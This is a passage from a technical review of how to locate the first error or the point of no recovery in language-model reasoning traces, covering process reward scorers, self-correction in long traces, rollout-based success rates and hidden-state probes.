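GSM8K solutions average only about five steps, so an error can affect only a few later ones. The gains were larger on tasks where errors could spread further. On a structured addition task with Llama 3.3 70B, PRO scored 98.4 against GoV's 99.4 at the smallest size, but 56.5 against 46.6 at the largest. On medical reasoning with planted errors, PRO's F1 was 2 to 19 points higher, depending on the judge, but it also raised more false alarms. With Qwen2.5-32B, it accepted 71% of the faultless medical traces, while GoV accepted 82%.

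PRO's parts also depend heavily on one another, and looking for consequences without tracing them back can evidently make results worse. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, removing the final choice among candidates lowered F1 from 79.1 to 57.8, below the 68.6 that remained after removing all three of the method's additions.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measures this problem as the number of steps between the true first error and the one the model names. A small Qwen3 model had to find a single error planted in each of a set of arithmetic chains and equation solutions. It often named the right step but sometimes named a later one.

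### Traces that correct themselves

Most of these results come from solutions with fewer than ten steps, but a reasoning model's trace can have hundreds, and small false alarm rates matter much more at that length. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 96.4% of the error-free GSM8K solutions, which implies a false alarm on about 0.7% of steps. If the same rate applied independently to each step of a 200-step trace, the scorer would accept only about 24% of error-free traces.

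Long traces also make the target less clear, because the model may later correct an error, for example by adding F to D's list. By the definition above, the incomplete list is still the first error, even if only a later, uncorrected error makes the answer wrong.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a scorer that allows for corrections. For each step, it estimates the probability $b_t$ that the step breaks valid reasoning and the probability $r_t$ that it repairs an earlier error. The probability $g_t$ that the trace contains no uncorrected error is then

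$$g_t=(1-b_t)\,g_{t-1}+r_t\,(1-g_{t-1})$$

Suppose the reasoning is certainly valid before D, and the scorer gives the incomplete list a break probability of 0.9. Then *g* falls to 0.1. If the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.02, *g* stays low, at about 0.11. If the model then adds F, and the scorer gives that step a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, *g* rises to about 0.91.

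The scorer averaged 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.6 for one trained only on human labels. Most of the gain came from adding final answers to the training data, since a simpler way of combining them with human labels reached 61.5. Without repairs, the score was 64.5. However, ProcessBench is a poor test of repairs because the task is to find the earliest error, whether or not the solution later corrects it.

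Gan and colleagues also report beating Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the MATH part of the benchmark, 71.5 to 67.3. That lead depends on their own measurement of the older Qwen scorer. Pisano and Navigli report 77.6 for it.

The previous state also influences the next much less in the trained scorer than in the worked example. This influence, $1-b_t-r_t$, was 0.93 for the step after D in the example but had a median of 0.09 in the trained scorer. The scorer therefore appears to assess most prefixes almost afresh, whether or not it rated the reasoning valid one step earlier. One possible reason is that it had almost no labelled repairs to learn from, because PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error.

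Recognising a repair requires more than spotting a word such as "wait". *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematical benchmarks and found that what they wrote after their first candidate answer mostly confirmed it. *FoE* (2026) separates true corrections from fake ones, which only appear to fix the error. In the first solution within a trace, 67.1% of cases were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In later solutions, true corrections were no longer the most common outcome. A scorer that treated every apparent correction as a repair would therefore often accept a trace that still contained its error.

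Newer benchmarks test longer or altered traces. DeltaBench, by He, Li and colleagues (2025), covers errors in long chains of thought, and Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that even strong scorers and judges have difficulty with them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests whether a model can recover after its chain is altered in one of seven ways, such as by inserting the start of an unrelated chain. The same model continues from the altered chain. It can pass this test without naming the faulty step, so passing doesn't show that it can locate an error.

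## Finding the step after which the answer is lost

A model may correct the first error in its trace and then reach a wrong answer because of a later one. Another way to locate the failure is to find the point of no recovery, the step after which the model's own continuations almost never reach the correct answer. To find it, researchers cut the trace after a step, have the model continue from that prefix many times, and count how many of these rollouts end correctly. This requires knowing the correct final answer, but not judging the individual steps.

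### The best reachable value

A low success rate at one step doesn't show that the answer is lost, because the trace may get back on course. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, therefore take later steps into account as well. If $V_t$ is the chance that a rollout from the prefix ending at step $t$ is correct, the best reachable value is the highest such chance at that step or any later one:

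$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}$$

This value cannot rise as the trace goes on. The point of no recovery is the first step where it is 0.1 or less.

Suppose a five-step trace ends in a wrong answer, and researchers sample 16 rollouts from each prefix. Step 0 is the question before any reasoning.

| Step | Correct rollouts (of 16) | Success rate | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
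| 1 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The point of no recovery is step 4. Step 2 doesn't qualify, although only one rollout succeeds from it, because five succeed from step 3. The threshold is 0.1, so a step with one lucky success in 16 rollouts still counts as lost, while a step with two (0.125) counts as recoverable.

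Other rules give different steps. The step with the lowest success rate, for example, is step 5. In the data of Subhnil and colleagues, that rule matched the point of no recovery in only 15% of the relevant traces from the smaller of two models and 13% from the larger.

In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to reject bad steps as it writes, before any later steps exist. For this training, they mark the first step at which the success rate has fallen at least 30% below its starting value. In the example, step 2 is marked because it is the first step with a success rate of 0.44 or less.

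### False steps and lost answers

In the eight-node search that forgets D-F, the first error is the incomplete list of D's neighbours. Suppose the model goes back and finds F in 40% of rollouts from that point, and makes no other mistakes. The success rate is then 0.4, well above the threshold. Once the model has written that level 4 is empty, it may recheck D in only 5% of rollouts. The false statement about level 4 is then the point of no recovery, although the first error came earlier. A slip that doesn't affect the answer, such as forgetting B-C, need not lower the success rate at all.

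Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that a false statement in a chain of thought can have little effect on the final answer. They took 90 points at which a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a remark that the model had made an error and that the answer should be a specific wrong value. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately. It was right 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the remark. However, a model may be less likely to reject its own errors than an inserted one.

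*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example without a planted error, estimating the success rate at each line break of a long trace from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think with 16 rollouts each time. In roughly the first quarter of the trace, the model repeatedly set up an area calculation, made mistakes in it and corrected them. The success rate moved between 0.62 and 1.00 during this part, though some of that movement is probably sampling noise, and then settled at 1.

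First errors and points of no recovery can also lie far apart in a trace. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to label the steps in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions to competition problems, and people checked the labels. More than 85% of the changes from a valid step to an invalid one came in the first 30% of the trace. In the traces that Subhnil and colleagues studied, the median point of no recovery came 70% to 75% of the way through. The two studies used different models and problems, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how long an error takes to become unrecoverable.

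Zhu and colleagues also resampled from the last valid step before an error. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. In most of the others, then, the model failed even from a prefix without the error, so removing that error was not enough.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Save the Good Prefix*. The prefix, meaning the part before the first error, made up 34% of a failed trace on average. On 8 of 30 competition questions, a model that had failed in all 32 full attempts succeeded at least once when it continued from such prefixes. But the model continued each prefix 32 times, which could add up to about a thousand extra attempts per question, so some of the successes may be due only to more sampling.

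A model can also lose the answer without writing anything false. For example, it might start checking every pair of nodes and reach its token limit before it finishes.

Zhou and colleagues prove a related point about the exact chance of success. For a fixed way of continuing, its expected value after the next step equals its value now:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}\mid \text{prefix up to } t]=V_t$$

If a model has a 0.5 chance of reaching the correct answer from a given prefix, the next step might be equally likely to raise that chance to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. Any trace that starts with some chance of success and ends in a wrong answer must include a drop in that chance. The drop shows where the outcome was decided, but not that the step was false or unreasonable.

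### Sampling error and cost

With $K$ independent rollouts, the standard error of an estimated success rate is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. For a true rate of 0.5 and 16 rollouts, this is 0.125, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 can't be distinguished from noise. Xiong and colleagues calculate that detecting a change of this size 80% of the time would take about 1,600 rollouts at each of the two prefixes. With 16 rollouts, they could detect only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between consecutive steps, depending on the model. In one trace from Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 0.89 to 0.19, but the change at each step was too small to distinguish from noise. They therefore compare each step with the start of the trace, add rollouts only where the result is unclear, and leave a step unlabelled if the result is still unclear after 16 rollouts.

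Taking the maximum over later steps can also place the estimated point of no recovery too late. Suppose the true success rate is 0.05 at each of the ten remaining steps. With 16 rollouts per step, any one step has a 19% chance of producing two or more successes, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 88%. This may partly explain the late positions that Subhnil and colleagues found, since most of their prefixes had only eight rollouts, where a single success is enough to exceed the threshold.

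Sampling 16 rollouts at every step of a 40-step trace takes 640 rollouts. Binary search takes about 96, because it tests only about six prefixes. It tests the middle step, continues in the earlier half if the success rate is low and in the later half if it is high, and repeats. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, used such a search to label the first wrong step. The search can fail if the success rate rises again after a drop. In the worked example, it could test step 2 first, find one success, move back to step 1, and wrongly settle on step 2.

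A coarse scan can reveal such dips before a finer search. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed traces from Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they show, the success rate was high at early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low.

Subhnil and colleagues tried a search that starts from every second step and then narrows the interval. It came within two steps of the labelled point in 80.4% of 818 traces and checked an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. However, they ran it on the same stored success rates used to define the labels. The result therefore shows how much of the scan a search can skip, but not how accurate the labels are.

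The result also depends on which model writes the rollouts. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most mistakes in rollout-based step labels to the limits of that model, which may fail to finish a solution that is correct so far. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a wrong step gets a good label because the model later corrects it. Both are problems when the labels are meant to show whether a step is correct. A point of no recovery, however, is relative to a model, and a stronger model might still recover from the same prefix.

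### Resampling single sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used rollouts to measure how much each sentence changes the final answer, for better or worse. They studied 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. For each sentence, they compared 100 rollouts that kept it with 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only the rollouts that replaced the sentence with one of different meaning. Traces averaged 144 sentences, so an average trace needed more than 14,000 rollouts.

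Sentences that planned or expressed doubt, including those that returned to an earlier point, changed the answers more than calculations did. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. These results are compatible because when a calculation is removed, the model can usually redo it before answering. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that removed ideas often reappear later in the trace, so it also counts how many times researchers must remove an idea before it stops reappearing.

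Arithmetic slips may still be harmful. A correct calculation has little measured effect because the model would normally reproduce it when resampled, but resampling an occasional slip would usually replace the wrong value with the right one, which could change the answer a great deal.

### Three kinds of failure

Subhnil and colleagues used the point of no recovery to test whether probes can explain a failure without rollouts at the time of use. They collected 144,000 traces from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. They then sampled rollouts from the smaller model's 28,699 wrong traces and the larger model's 24,871.

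These traces fall into three kinds. In a capability gap, the best reachable value is already 0.1 or less at step 0. In a near miss, it stays above 0.1 throughout, but the trace still ends in a wrong answer. The remaining traces are recoverable at first and become unrecoverable at some step. The table gives the share of each kind and how often a probe missed it.

| Kind of failure | Share, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
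|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe used the model's activations over the steps of a trace to estimate the chance that the final answer was right. A miss is a wrong trace for which this estimate was 50% or more at the end. The probe separated right traces from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only text features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful gain.

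At 8B, the probe missed a much larger share of the traces lost at one step than of the near misses. After controlling for length, difficulty, answer position and initial best reachable value, the miss rates still differed by 12.5 percentage points at 8B and 3.7 at 4B. One possible reason is that a trace lost at one step stays consistent with its wrong result afterward, while a near miss may still contain signs of an unsettled answer.

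But another probe of the same activations reversed the pattern. Subhnil and colleagues trained it to predict the success rate of rollouts from wrong traces and the final correctness of right ones. When a trace lost at one step was randomly paired with a near miss from the 8B model, the original probe scored the lost trace higher in 76% of pairs and the new probe did so in 40%. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the change of labels may not be the only cause.

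A separate classifier used transcoder features, like those in the attribution graphs described earlier, to distinguish capability gaps from traces lost at one step. Its AUROC was 0.72 at 8B and 0.67 at 4B, compared with 0.67 and 0.62 for the best methods that didn't use activations. Such a classifier could help decide whether another attempt is worthwhile, but these scores are low, and only the 8B result passed the required margin. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates unlucky failures from those that more sampling doesn't fix. It uses patterns across several failed attempts at a problem to predict which intervention will help.

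### Locating the step with a probe

Most of the probes described in earlier sections detect an error without locating it. Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes to find the point of no recovery and compared them with a rule that uses only the length of the trace. For a trace with $L$ steps, the rule predicts

$$t=\operatorname{round}\big(f(L-1)\big)$$

where $f$ is a fixed fraction that they fitted on other problems. A prediction counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the labelled point.

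| Model and probe | Probe's hit rate | Length rule's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained to name the step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, trained to name the step, tested on a separate set of labels | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 4B, trained on rollout success rates | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| 4B, trained only on final answers | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| 8B, trained on rollout success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

These are averages over repeated training runs, and no single probe beat the length rule in any of them. The first probe fell short even though it read the complete trace and was trained to predict the correct step. Averaging five copies of it did beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two training variants, which suggests that the activations contain a little information beyond length. The probe trained on success rates was poor even at its own task. At 4B, its estimates were off by 0.123 on average, compared with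 0.104 for predicting zero everywhere.

These results don't rule out that a better probe would succeed. Because of an alignment problem, the activations came from slightly too early in the text, so for about half the traces the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy. Subhnil and colleagues labelled 815 traces twice, with different numbers of rollouts, and assigned 84 of them a different kind of failure the second time. They consider this noise the more serious limitation.

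Each rollout could use at most 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could use about 16,000, so some prefixes may look unrecoverable only because the rollouts ended too soon. This would affect early prefixes most, since they leave the most work to do, and could inflate the count of capability gaps.

### Applying the method to a graph search

All these results come from one family of models and from hard mathematics, where a single step contained at least 400 tokens. An error in a graph search can take up much less text. A sentence that lists D's neighbours might take 20 tokens, so one step could contain 20 such lists. A prediction counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the correct one in either direction, which leaves a window of at least 2,000 tokens. Even a probe with a perfect hit rate could therefore leave about a hundred lists to check for a forgotten edge.

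Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to reject and rewrite its own bad steps. With steps of up to 2,048 tokens, this raised its average accuracy on competition mathematics from 54.5% to 64.6%. The benefit disappeared with steps of 256 tokens (54.7%) or 512 tokens (54.4%). Bad short steps may be hard to recognise because a short step usually changes the chance of success very little.

A harmful error in a graph search could be easier to detect. If the model rarely rechecks its neighbour lists, a single sentence that omits the edge D-F would lower the success rate from near 1 to near 0, and 16 rollouts from each side of that sentence would show the drop clearly. Researchers could cut the trace after each node and use the replay checker to find the first false statement. Rollouts from that point would show whether the model tends to recover. None of these studies did this, although the repair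 experiment by Li and colleagues came close by resampling from just before the first error.

The three kinds of failure would also fit long searches poorly. On a graph with 400 edges, the model's chance of success, calculated earlier as 9%, is below the threshold from the start. If the model gets the first 400 of its 800 checks right, its chance rises to 30%, and an error it makes then and doesn't correct counts as a point of no recovery. If it makes such an error within the first 30 checks, the trace counts as a capability gap, even though the problem is the same and the model can do every step.

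The choice of question also affects which rollouts count as successes, because only the final answer has to be right, even if the reasoning is wrong. Suppose the question is whether A has a path to H, and the trace has already dropped node F. A rollout that then uses a nonexistent edge E-H will answer "yes" and count as a recovery. Asking for the path itself and checking each edge would exclude that case.
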